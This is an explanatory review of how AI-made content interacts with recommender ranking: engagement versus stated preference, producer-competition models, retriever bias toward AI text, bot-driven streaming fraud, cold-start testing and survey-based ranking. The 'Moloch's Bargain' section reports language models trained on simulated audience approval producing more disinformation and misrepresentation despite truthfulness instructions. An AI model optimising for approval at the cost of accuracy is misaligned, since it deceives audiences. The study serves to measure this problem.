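In the first two cases, viewers get better videos when the supply grows, even though those videos fall further short of the best available. The videos get worse only in the third case. This requires pull to vary more than worth, and the videos with the most pull to be mostly the less worthwhile ones. More precisely, the correlation between pull and worth, multiplied by pull's standard deviation, has to be below −1. The example leaves out the time people lose to unwanted viewing, so it probably understates the harm.

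The Twitter audit gives a rough idea of which case applies. People rated tweets selected for engagement slightly higher overall, as in the first two rows, but rated the political ones lower, as in the third. AI-generated political content therefore seems more likely than AI-generated music to widen the gap between engagement and users' own judgments.

AI-made content would make feeds worse in this way only if generative models added highly engaging items more readily than worthwhile ones. The recommender would also need enough early viewers to identify the engaging items, and users would have to keep watching instead of muting the accounts or leaving. Feeds could instead improve if AI mostly made things users need, such as a good guide to a town too small to have a human-written one.

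No study appears to have directly measured whether engagement ranking overvalues AI-made content. Milli, Gauthier, Epstein, Kim and their colleagues didn't report separate results for AI-made posts, and the research on AI-made music, books and images mostly counts streams, ratings and sales. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the Twitter audit on a current feed and identifying the AI-made posts. If users spent equal time on AI-made and human-made posts but said they wanted fewer of the AI-made ones, engagement ranking would be overvaluing AI-made content.

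## How producers adapt to the ranking

Producers adjust what they make when a platform changes its ranking. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that musicians have changed the length and structure of their songs to suit Spotify's recommender and payment rules. Personalized recommendations have also led film companies to make low-budget films for specific audiences.

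Economists and computer scientists use game theory to study how producers adapt to a ranking. Game theory analyzes choices whose payoff depends on what others choose. Experiments that re-rank a fixed set of posts leave out producers' adaptation. The game theory results on AI are mostly predictions, and many follow from one or two assumptions about how generators work.

### A contest for one listener

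In the basic game, each producer makes one item and pays for it once, however many people see it. Better items cost more to make. The recommender shows each user the item that suits them best, and that item's producer earns 1 for each user who is shown it. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no producer could gain by changing only their own choice. It is a prediction of where competition would settle, and that outcome may be bad for everyone involved.

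Suppose two musicians compete for one listener, who is worth 1 to the winner, and a song of quality q costs q² to make. No pair of fixed quality choices is stable. If both make songs of quality 0.5, each wins half the time, and either could win every time with a slightly better song. If they keep raising quality until it reaches 1, the cost equals the prize, and one of them would do better to make nothing. The other could then win with almost no effort.

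In equilibrium, each musician therefore picks a quality between 0 and 1 at random, with probability q² that it falls below q. A song of quality q then wins with probability q² and costs q² to make, so every choice brings an expected profit of zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this randomness as differences between producers.

More competition makes the best song worse in this game. Its expected quality is 0.80 with two musicians, 0.69 with ten and 0.67 with a thousand, because each musician has a smaller chance of winning and so puts in less effort. In the earlier example of 4,000 AI-made items, a larger supply could only raise the best quality, because the human-made items there stayed the same.

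### When producers specialize

With two listeners, producers must also choose whom to please. Suppose one listener likes only jazz and the other only metal. A song with jazz quality a and metal quality b costs:

cost = (a² + b²)^(β/2)

The exponent β determines how steeply production costs rise with quality. A pure jazz or pure metal song of quality 1 costs 1 to make. A song that offers quality 1 in both styles costs 1.41 if β is 1, 2 if β is 2, and 4 if β is 4. When β is below 2, the blend costs less than two separate songs and all producers make the same blend, but when β is above 2, they specialize.

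The threshold rises without limit as the two listeners' tastes converge. It equals 2 / (1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the lists of numbers that represent their tastes. The threshold is 2 for listeners with nothing in common (90 degrees) and 4 at 60 degrees.

The number of producers doesn't affect the threshold. A large increase in AI-made songs would therefore not push producers toward or away from niches, unless AI also changed the cost of combining styles. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that producers never need to specialize if they pay only for the strongest style in a song. A generator that could add good metal to a good jazz song at no extra cost would come close to that case, so it would favor blends.

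Specialization also lets producers earn a profit, because they compete less within each genre. With two producers and the jazz and metal listeners, each producer's expected profit is 1 − 2/β once β exceeds 2, or 0.5 when β is 4. When everyone makes the same blend, profit is zero. Producers still cover the whole range of mixtures between jazz and metal, rather than dividing neatly into the two. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) finds a sharper division in a related game, with each producer concentrating on a single feature of the content.

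Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated tastes from 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. Specialization became more likely when the recommender used more numbers to describe each viewer's tastes. A platform might therefore change what producers make by adjusting a technical setting that nobody thinks of as content policy. But the ratings only describe viewers, and the researchers assumed the production costs, so the exercise can't show whether film studios respond this way.

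### Clickbait and quality together

Producers can also attract attention with tricks that users dislike. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, give each item two features, quality and clickbait, where clickbait stands for anything that raises engagement but leaves users worse off. In a simple version of their model:

- engagement = quality + clickbait
- benefit to the viewer = 1 + quality − clickbait
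- cost to the producer = quality + g × clickbait

g is the cost of clickbait relative to quality and is always below 1. Viewers skip any item whose benefit to them is negative.

A producer who wants more engagement adds clickbait first, because that takes less work than improving quality. Once any more clickbait would drive the viewer away, the producer has to improve quality to make up for adding it. Quality and clickbait therefore rise together. For example, someone who has spent weeks researching a video still gives it a lurid thumbnail, and the research keeps viewers watching despite it.

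The table shows the equilibrium when two producers compete for one viewer who is worth 1 to them.

| Ranking rule | Average quality | Average clickbait | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, g = 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| Engagement, g = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

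Average quality falls as clickbait gets harder to make, because producers still need clickbait to compete and have fewer resources left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform might improve the quality of what people watch by publishing its ranking formula, as Twitter did in 2023, since producers would no longer have to work out how to game it. But the last column shows that viewers benefit slightly less when clickbait is easier to make, because the extra clickbait more than cancels out the extra quality.

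If AI halves the cost of producing both quality and clickbait, average quality in the second row rises from 0.52 to 1.12, but the viewer's benefit still stays close to zero. Under a ranking by quality alone (the last row), the same saving would raise the benefit from 1.67 to 2.33. In this model, whether the savings from AI benefit viewers or go into more clickbait depends on the ranking rule. However, a platform can't observe quality directly, so it could only approximate a ranking by quality, for instance by surveying users.

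Random choice does well here because the example gives an item made with no effort a benefit of 1. If such items were worth nothing, random choice and engagement ranking would both leave the viewer with zero. Engagement ranking can also beat random choice when viewers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. But such differences can make engagement ranking produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each producer then aims at one group of viewers and has little reason to invest in quality.

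The evidence that quality and clickbait rise together is weak. Immorlica and colleagues used answers that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users, measuring clickbait by the tweet author's anger and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between anger and likes was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so angry tweets may get more of them because of the anger. Many other emotions, including positive ones, were also correlated with more likes.

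### Human and AI producers in one contest

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, add AI to the game and let producers share the audience instead of awarding each user to a single winner. A producer's share of a topic's audience equals their share of everything made on that topic, counting both quality and quantity. What a generator can make depends on what people have made:

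AI output = a × (human output)^b

The variable *a* measures how efficiently the generator uses its training data, and *b*, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how fast its output grows with more data. If *a* is 1 and people have made 100 units of content, the generator makes 10 units when *b* is 0.5 and 63 when *b* is 0.9. A single AI producer would get 9 percent of the audience in the first case and 39 percent in the second. Ten AI producers with *b* at 0.9 would together get 86 percent.

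When everyone can use the generator for free, one equilibrium is for the producers with the highest costs to switch to AI while the rest keep working by hand. More producers switch as AI improves, or as the number of producers grows faster than the audience. Market data fit parts of this prediction. New authors on Amazon use AI more than established ones, and the weaker stock-image artists seem to have left.

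In simulations, better AI reduced the total output and earnings of human producers but raised the average earnings of those who remained. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to reduced competition. However, the average can also rise because low earners leave, even if nobody gains. For example, three producers earning 10, 4 and 1 average 5. If the last two switch to AI and the first's earnings fall to 8, the average for human producers rises to 8.

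Human producers also moved to different topics. The simulation had five topics, the largest with twenty times the audience of the smallest. While AI was weak, people concentrated on the popular topics. Once AI was strong enough, they moved to niche ones, because it had learned most about the topics where people had made the most content.

Human producers survive in this model because the generator needs their work. If people stopped producing, AI output would fall to zero. In one case with two producers, this dependence prevents any stable outcome:

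1. The first producer switches to AI, and the second responds to the tougher competition by making less.
2. The generator then has less to learn from, so the first producer goes back to working by hand.
3. The second producer now switches to AI, and the cycle repeats with the roles reversed.

Real AI models keep what they have already learned when people stop writing, but they need new human work to cover new events and styles. Yao and colleagues also cite studies in which models got worse when trained on too much AI-made material. The assumption is therefore more plausible for news than for recipes or explanations of algebra. *How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) models competition over time and reaches a harsher result. In its model, human production eventually stops in every topic, and the best a person can do is delay that point and earn as much as possible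 beforehand.

### Why copying weakens the reward for effort

AI tools also let producers benefit from their rivals' work. Suppose a reporter and a rewriter each have articles of quality 0.4 and split the audience evenly. The reporter then pays for more research, which raises the quality of their articles to 0.5. If the rewriter uses an AI tool to draw on those articles and raises their own quality to 0.5 as well, the reporter still gets only half the audience.

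*Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) proves that such spillovers can leave a contest without a stable outcome, both when the best item takes the whole audience and when producers share it in proportion to quality. The paper proposes a rule that rewards each producer for their own quality, regardless of anyone else's. The platform sets a maximum share for each producer and multiplies it by the quality of their work. With a maximum of 50 percent, the reporter's share of attention would rise from 20 to 25 percent, even if the rewriter improved just as much.

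This rule always has a stable outcome that is at least as good for every producer as any other stable outcome. But the platform has to measure quality and leave some attention unassigned, which Ohayon and colleagues suggest it could fill with AI-made material. Finding even an approximately best set of maximum shares is also computationally hard, except in special cases. The rule would be difficult to apply to a feed with millions of producers.

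### When the generator makes the wrong mix

In Yao and colleagues' contest model, AI changes how much producers create on each topic. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) looks at variety within a single topic, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball. Each producer can make one picture by hand, to their own taste, or take one from a free generator whose output they can't control. The platform can't tell handmade pictures from generated ones.

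Suppose half the audience wants retrievers and half wants Shiba Inus, and producers' own tastes are divided the same way. The generator draws retrievers 90 percent of the time. To find what a picture earns its producer, divide the share of the audience that wants its breed by the share of pictures that show that breed, then take the square root. A picture therefore earns 1 when supply matches demand. Making a picture by hand costs 1.

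| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever pictures | 50% | 86% | 78% |
| Shiba Inu pictures | 50% | 14% | 22% |
| Producers working by hand | 100% | 5% | 14% |
| Engagement, compared with before AI | 100% | 92% | 96% |

When AI is available, a Shiba Inu picture earns about 1.87 and a retriever picture 0.76. A producer who draws a Shiba Inu by hand makes a profit of 0.87. A producer who uses the generator expects the same profit, mostly from retrievers, so neither producer has a reason to switch methods.

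The bonus in the last column is a flat payment of 0.41 for every picture that earns at least 1.5. It makes drawing Shiba Inus by hand more attractive, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI to pay it. But the mix never returns to exactly 50–50. If it did, all pictures would earn the same, including any bonus, and using the free generator would be more profitable than drawing by hand. Everyone would use the generator, and 90 percent of the pictures would be retrievers. Chaimanowong proves that any generator whose mix differs from the audience's tastes distorts supply under every bonus of this kind.

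Chaimanowong argues that a well-chosen bonus can also raise the platform's profit. In this example, however, the bonuses would cost the platform more than it earned from the extra engagement unless it kept at least 72 percent of all revenue. Chaimanowong puts the platform's usual share at 30 to 45 percent.

The distortion depends on producers being unable to control what the generator produces. If they could get a picture of a Shiba Inu just by asking, they would quickly make up the shortage, since those pictures earn about two and a half times as much. Chaimanowong replies that making a request more and more specific eventually takes effort. This argument is more convincing for fine details of style than for dog breeds.

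The evidence on whether AI reduces variety is mixed. Chaimanowong cites studies in which AI use made content more alike, but Goldberg and Lam found slightly more variety in stock images after AI arrived. Buyers and sellers of stock images search by keyword, which may show sellers where the gaps are.

### Stronger winners, a longer tail and a missing middle

Some models predict that AI will help the most popular items and niche items as a group, at the expense of those in the middle. For example, the most popular items might go from 50 to 55 percent of attention and niche items from 10 to 17 percent, while the middle falls from 40 to 28 percent.

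*The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* predicts gains at the top and in the niches. It assumes that traffic rises with a power of quality:

traffic = constant × quality^k

An item that is twice as good gets four times the traffic if k is 2 and sixteen times if k is 4. A high k therefore favors the best items, much like a high sharpness of choice. The model assumes that AI increases the supply of high-quality items, which a high k favors, and that cheap production adds niche items, so both predictions follow almost directly. It does not explain why the best items would belong to today's top producers or why people would find the niche ones.

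Oddly, the model's penalty for information overload grows with the quality of content rather than the number of items, so very good content makes users worse off. Book data support only part of the prediction, since Reimers and Waldfogel found gains only below the top ranks.

Zhang and Zhang explain the missing middle by assuming that AI has a quality ceiling. Suppose an item sells for a price equal to its quality, AI can make items of quality up to 1 for free, and a person can make an item of quality q at a cost of 0.2q². A producer who uses AI earns 1. Someone who makes an item of quality 1.2 by hand earns 0.91 after costs. To match the AI user, they would have to reach a quality of about 1.38. Nobody makes items between 1 and 1.38, although buyers would pay more for them than for AI-made ones. The least skilled producers leave the market, those in the middle use AI, and only the most skilled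 keep working by hand.

The gap moves with AI's ceiling, which seems to be rising, judging by the AI novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues found near the top of their sample. If AI could match the best human work, there would be no separate market for people in this model.

Zhang and Zhang also simulated the transition with 50 human producers, 3 AI models and 1,000 consumers. Many human producers failed at first because AI cut their income faster than they could learn new skills, but the market then partly recovered. Those who competed on technical skill dropped out, while those who turned to creative work survived. However, the researchers had tuned the simulation so that some, but not all, human producers would survive. It can illustrate how a collapse and recovery might happen, but it isn't evidence that human producers would survive.

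### Generators trained on audience response

In the clickbait model, a person decides how much clickbait to use. A generator trained on audience reactions could learn such tricks without anyone choosing them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

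A model wrote two versions of a text for each product, candidate or article. The language model GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the versions that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the audience's comments, so that it can learn why a version won.

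They tested the trained models on 1,024 new cases per task. GPT-4o checked the texts for false or harmful content, and human raters checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50, in percentage points.

| Task and problem | Qwen: gain | Qwen: texts with the problem | Llama: gain | Llama: texts with the problem |
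|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.69% → 29.87% | 4.9 | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social posts: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social posts: encouraging unsafe behavior | 7.5 | 1.60% → 1.86% | 2.4 | 0.98% → 1.37% |

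Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known result is that disinformation in Qwen's social posts rose 188.6 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell 29 percent, while Llama's win rate still improved. Qwen's posts contained less disinformation after training than Llama's did before training, so the choice of model affected disinformation more than the training did.

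The summary of El and Zou's results pairs some figures from different runs. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales from Llama trained by rejection fine-tuning alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing from Llama trained with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7 percent. The election figures combine results from different models, and only the figures for social posts all come from a single run.

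Many of the errors were small. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, where the article reported at least 78, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Such details make a text more vivid, and the simulated audience had no source to check them against. In the clickbait model's terms, the generator loses nothing by inventing a detail, and the audience can't see the harm.

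El and Zou also tested real people, but only on Llama's sales pitches. The participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, which is very unlikely to be chance. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make text more persuasive to real people. Misrepresentation in those pitches rose only from about 23 to about 27 in 1,024, so people must have preferred most of them for reasons other than deception, such as clearer or livelier writing.

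The simulated audience also had to choose one of the two texts and never encountered the same producer twice. On a real platform, people can ignore both, report a false post or unfollow an account that has misled them, and X lowers the score of posts it predicts users will report. These responses would penalize some false claims, but only those that users notice, and they probably wouldn't notice an invented death toll of 80.

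## How AI-made content distorts the signals recommenders learn from

A recommender ranks items by their content and by how people have responded to them. AI-made content can make both kinds of evidence less reliable, even if nobody has trained the generator to appeal to an audience. Ranking models may score machine-written text too highly, and bots may play songs that no person has heard. Mass uploads also use up the showings that platforms set aside for new items. The recommender then trains on data affected by all three problems.

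### Rewrites that outrank their originals

Source bias is a ranking model's tendency to score AI-made items above human-made items with similar content. Researchers first found it in search. A neural retriever, a common type of search model, turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, then scores each document by comparing its list with the query's. X's Phoenix model matches posts to users in much the same way. The score should reflect meaning, but the lists also carry traces of style.

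In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and about 110,000 Wikipedia passages. Raters who compared about 50 pairs from each collection found the two versions equally relevant to the query in all but one case. The researchers then ran searches on a mix of originals and rewrites. The table shows how often each version of the correct abstract came first.

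| Model | Original first | AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| ANCE, a neural retriever | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| monoT5, which re-orders BM25's results | 19.7% | 39.7% |

One explanation is that AI text is more predictable. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and equals 1 divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) the model gives each word. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity is 4. If the third word is instead a surprising one with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 20. Language models favor likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human writing.

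Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tested this by varying how randomly Llama 2 chose its words. Less random rewrites had lower perplexity and got higher scores from ANCE. They also estimated perplexity's causal effect for six models on three collections. The effect was significant and in the expected direction in 10 of the 18 cases, though they describe it as relatively weak. Their estimate assumes that AI rewriting changes a score only through perplexity, so it would wrongly include the effect of any other change in style.

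Later tests suggest that the bias toward AI rewrites depends on how the retrievers were trained. All four neural retrievers in the original experiment had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result but couldn't extend it to models without that training. Before training on MS MARCO, a retriever called Contriever ranked the original abstract first for 27.7 percent of queries and the rewrite first for 22.7 percent. Afterward, the figures were 24.0 and 31.0 percent. Another retriever that hadn't trained on MS MARCO favored the rewritten abstracts but the original Wikipedia passages. Perplexity, measured with the retrievers themselves, agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance.

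In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored AI text in all 70 retriever-dataset pairs, 61 of them significantly. The other eight favored it in only 45 of 112 pairs. In the MS MARCO dataset, passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest and to use slightly rarer words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a model that learns to recognize relevant passages partly by style will also favor AI text.

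But predictability alone explains at most about 0.1 percent of the variation in the retrievers' scores, as its correlation with them never exceeded 0.033 in size. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing training examples that differed less in style.

### From search to recommendation

In *Exploring the Escalation of Source Bias in User, Data, and Recommender System*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rewrite Amazon product descriptions, then tested how four recommender designs ranked the originals and the rewrites. They tested each design with two different language models to process the text. The AI version ranked higher in 21 of 24 combinations of design, language model and product category.

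These recommenders represented each product only by its description. A commercial recommender also uses what similar people bought or watched, which rewriting the description doesn't change. Source bias should therefore matter most for new items, because the system has little data on them besides their content.

*Scale over Preference* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-made videos did worse than human-made ones on one channel of a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In 178,854 pairs matched on features such as topic and creator, the AI-made video typically got 59 fewer showings in its first 31 days than the human-made one. In a separate matched comparison, viewers were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI-made video past the platform's minimum time.

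This doesn't contradict the text experiments, since the feed ranked videos and learned from viewers' reactions. But it suggests that a preference for AI-made content in one part of a system doesn't necessarily determine what people see. The study counted videos as AI-made only if they were made with the platform's own AI tools, though a detection service found that most of the others were human-made.

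### Songs that only bots play

Fraudsters can use AI to make songs and bots to play them. Streaming services typically pay royalties from a shared pool in proportion to plays. Suppose a $1 million pool covers 250 million plays. If bots add 5 million plays of a fraudster's songs, the fraudster collects about $19,600 and everyone else's payments fall by about 2 percent.

Before AI song generators, a fraudster would upload a few tracks and have bots play them constantly. This was easy to spot because unknown songs suddenly had millions of plays. McEvoy (2025), in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, explains that fraudsters can now upload huge numbers of songs and play each one only a few thousand times.

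In 2026 a North Carolina musician pleaded guilty to a scheme that collected more than $8 million by using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times, according to *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026), an article by the US law firm Venable. If there were 200,000 songs with 10,000 plays each, the total would be 2 billion plays, and each song would have earned about $40. The same plays on 20 songs would have given each one 100 million, enough to stand out among the world's most played tracks.

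When bot plays are spread across many songs, a few thousand plays won't put a song on the charts, but they lift it above most of the catalog, where a recommender might look for promising new music. In the Music Lab follow-up, false popularity figures partly came true once people saw them. Bots can also create false connections between songs. If they play well-known songs alongside the AI-made tracks to look like ordinary listeners, collaborative filtering may start suggesting those tracks to real fans of the well-known songs.

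A platform may not detect distorted signals through its usual accuracy tests. In *The Role of Fake Users in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Betello added fake users who chose random, popular or unpopular items, or stuck to one genre. A standard accuracy measure stayed relatively stable.

Deezer pays much less for an account's plays beyond the first 1,000, so a fraudster would need at least 5,000 accounts to earn the full rate on 5 million plays. That makes fraud more expensive, but it protects the recommender only if Deezer also keeps fake plays out of the recommender's training data.

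Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that streaming fraud takes at least $1 billion a year, or about 5 percent of streaming revenue. On Deezer, fraudulent plays of AI-made tracks make up at most about 2.6 percent of streams, if the 2025 fraud rate still holds. Both figures could be right, since bots also play human-made music.

### The cost of trying new items

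A platform has to show a new item to some people before it can tell whether others will like it. If the number of uploads doubles, the platform must either double the total number of test showings or give each upload half as many.

Suppose a platform gets 50,000 uploads a day, of which 2,500 are good and the rest are ordinary. It shows each one 100 times. People like good items 10 percent of the time and ordinary items 5 percent of the time, and an item passes the platform's test if it gets at least 8 likes. Then 50,000 ordinary AI-made items arrive.

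| | Before | Twice the showings | Half as many per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Test showings per item | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Total test showings | 5 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Good items that pass | 1,985 | 1,985 | 1,874 |
| Ordinary items that pass | 6,078 | 12,476 | 23,360 |
| Good items as a share of those that pass | 25% | 14% | 7% |

Shorter tests lose few good items, but they let many more ordinary ones through by luck, so each good item competes with three times as many others that passed. If the new uploads were as good as the old ones, the share in the last column would be 14 percent instead of 7.

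Some common testing methods show new items too often. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each item's success rate, based on its results so far, and shows the item with the highest estimate. For a new item, many systems draw the estimate uniformly from 0 to 100 percent. Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, points out that this assumes an average success rate of 50 percent. If the best existing item succeeds 10 percent of the time, a new item beats it in 90 percent of draws. After ten failures in a row, the new item still beats it in 31 percent of draws.

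With hundreds of weak items, some weak item will win almost every draw. Zhao's method lets the platform choose how often a new item should beat the current best, and it made testing more efficient in an online experiment with thumbnails. But a lower starting estimate applies to every new item, including the good ones.

Google uses another approach in a recommender described by Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*. New items compete only with one another for a fixed number of showings. A model predicts whether testing will help each item enough for the main recommender to pick it up:

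- Items with good prospects get only as many showings as they are likely to need.
- Borderline items get the maximum.
- Items with poor prospects get showings according to how viewers respond.

If uploads grow faster than the supply of test showings, the system cuts showings for items with poor prospects, so an influx of weak AI-made items would take fewer showings from promising ones. But the system's model learns from the items the main recommender selected in the past, so it may give unusual work too few showings for its appeal to become clear.

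Testing fewer items on users can also discourage creators. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* finds that more testing may slightly reduce users' satisfaction but leads people to create more. A platform has less reason to want that increase when many of the extra items are AI-made.

### Training on what the system chose to show

Because a recommender learns mostly from items it chose to show, a large supply can look like strong demand. Suppose 600 of 1,000 showings go to AI-made videos and 400 to human-made ones. If people click on 8 percent of the AI-made videos and 10 percent of the human-made ones, the AI-made videos get 48 clicks and the human-made ones get 40. A model will then favor the AI-made videos if it learns from the number of clicks, but the human-made ones if it learns from the click rate.

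The evidence that this feedback strengthens source bias comes from simulations. Zhou and colleagues trained recommenders on human-written product descriptions, simulated users' clicks on a mix of originals and AI rewrites, and retrained the models on those clicks. After ten rounds, every model favored AI text more strongly than before, even where it had initially favored human text. Recommendations also became less accurate as AI text took over.

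The simulated users made this outcome likely because, in the main version, they looked only at the top item, so a model that ranked AI text first received clicks on AI text. Three other ways of simulating clicks gave similar results, but none involved real people, who could get tired of AI-made items and skip them.

Shi and colleagues observed the opposite on the Chinese video platform between June 2024 and May 2025. After days with more AI-made uploads, new AI-made videos tended to be shown less often, and more of them were shown ten times or fewer. Human-made videos showed no such pattern. Viewers watched about as much of each video as before, so the growth in AI-made videos didn't seem to make the feed worse.

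The most likely reason is that viewers kept skipping AI-made videos and the recommender learned from the skips. Timing alone can't prove this, and several of the researchers work for Kuaishou, a short-video company. The same feedback would favor AI-made videos if viewers came to prefer them.

Creators who adopted the AI tools typically made four more videos in two months than similar creators who didn't, but got about the same total number of views. The platform therefore had to handle more videos for about the same amount of viewing.

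### How far detection can help

A reliable detector would let a platform limit test showings for AI-made items or leave them out of its training data. But if a service receives 90,000 human-made tracks a day, even a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly mark 900 of them as AI-made, or about 330,000 a year. On a service like Deezer, which keeps detected tracks out of its recommendations, the musicians who made those tracks would lose most of their chance to be discovered.

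The reliability of a mark also depends on how common AI-made music is. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of AI-made tracks and wrongly marks 1 percent of human-made ones. If half of all uploads are AI-made, 1 percent of the marked tracks are human-made. If only 1 percent of uploads are AI-made, half of the marked tracks are human-made. A detector whose marks are usually right on new uploads could therefore be wrong much more often when it marks tracks in an older catalog, where less of the music is AI-made.

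Evidence on detectors' real error rates is limited, and Venable lists false positives among the problems the music industry should study. The best check so far comes from books. The detector that Reimers and Waldfogel used found almost no AI text in books released before ChatGPT, so its false-positive rate on those books must have been close to zero. That test can't show how many AI books the detector misses or how it would perform on songs. Researchers could test a music detector the same way on recordings from before song generators existed, though those recordings wouldn't cover newer production styles.

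Partly AI-made work is hard to classify even when a detector labels every passage correctly. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a 25 percent threshold for calling a novel substantially AI-written, which excluded nearly half of the novels with some AI text. Deezer's count of AI-made tracks would leave out a song in which a person sings over a generated backing track.

Under a strict rule, small detector errors also add up. If a detector wrongly flags one passage in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a human-written book of 200 passages has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag. Under a 25 percent threshold, the chance of misclassifying the book is practically zero, but a book of the same length with 40 AI-written passages would also go undetected.

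Some repairs don't require detecting AI-made content. To counter source bias, Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite every training item, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and trained the recommender to give the original and the rewrite the same score. Services can identify fake plays from the behavior of the accounts, which also catches bots that play human-made songs.

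## Ranking by what users say they want, and by social goals

A platform that can't fully trust clicks and plays can ask users what they want. It can't ask everyone about everything, so it usually works in three steps:

1. It shows a one-question survey to a small random sample of users just after they have seen an item.
2. It trains a model to predict how any user would answer about any item.
3. It adds that prediction to the ranking score, with a weight.

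In the earlier example of videos A and B, the chance that a user would call a video worth the time is a prediction of this kind.

### From a few answers to everyone's score

Facebook ranks Reels, its short videos, partly by what users say they want, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Every day, randomly chosen users rate from 1 to 5 how well a video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta converts each rating to a yes or no, corrects for differences between people who answer and people who don't, and trains a small model on the results. The inputs to this model include the main recommender's predictions of what the user will do. The small model's output raises or lowers each video's score.

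Meta compared the model with the rule it had used before to guess people's interests.

| | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the videos it picked that matched | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of all matching videos that it picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Share of all its guesses that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Together these figures imply that viewers considered about 39 percent of videos a match. Guessing "no match" every time would have been right 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is much better, but more than a third of the videos it picks still don't match.

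In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Meta also reported that more people kept coming back, but gave no figure in its announcement.

Predictions of survey answers can be much weaker than this. One platform at the workshop behind the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions explained about 4 percent of the variation. But weak predictions are useful when there are many items to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the video with the best prediction out of ten would be 0.31 standard deviations better than average in the user's own judgment. Out of 1,000 videos, it would be 0.65 standard deviations better, compared with 3.24 if the predictions were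 perfect.

A platform can also limit the damage from bad predictions by acting only on confident ones. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that Meta tested on a video feed. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76. It gets a penalty if the chance is below 0.38, and the penalty grows as the chance falls, so a video at 0.28 loses twice as much as one at 0.33. A video between the two thresholds keeps its score.

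### The choice of question

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Many also give almost everything a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. To address this, YouTube has offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding."

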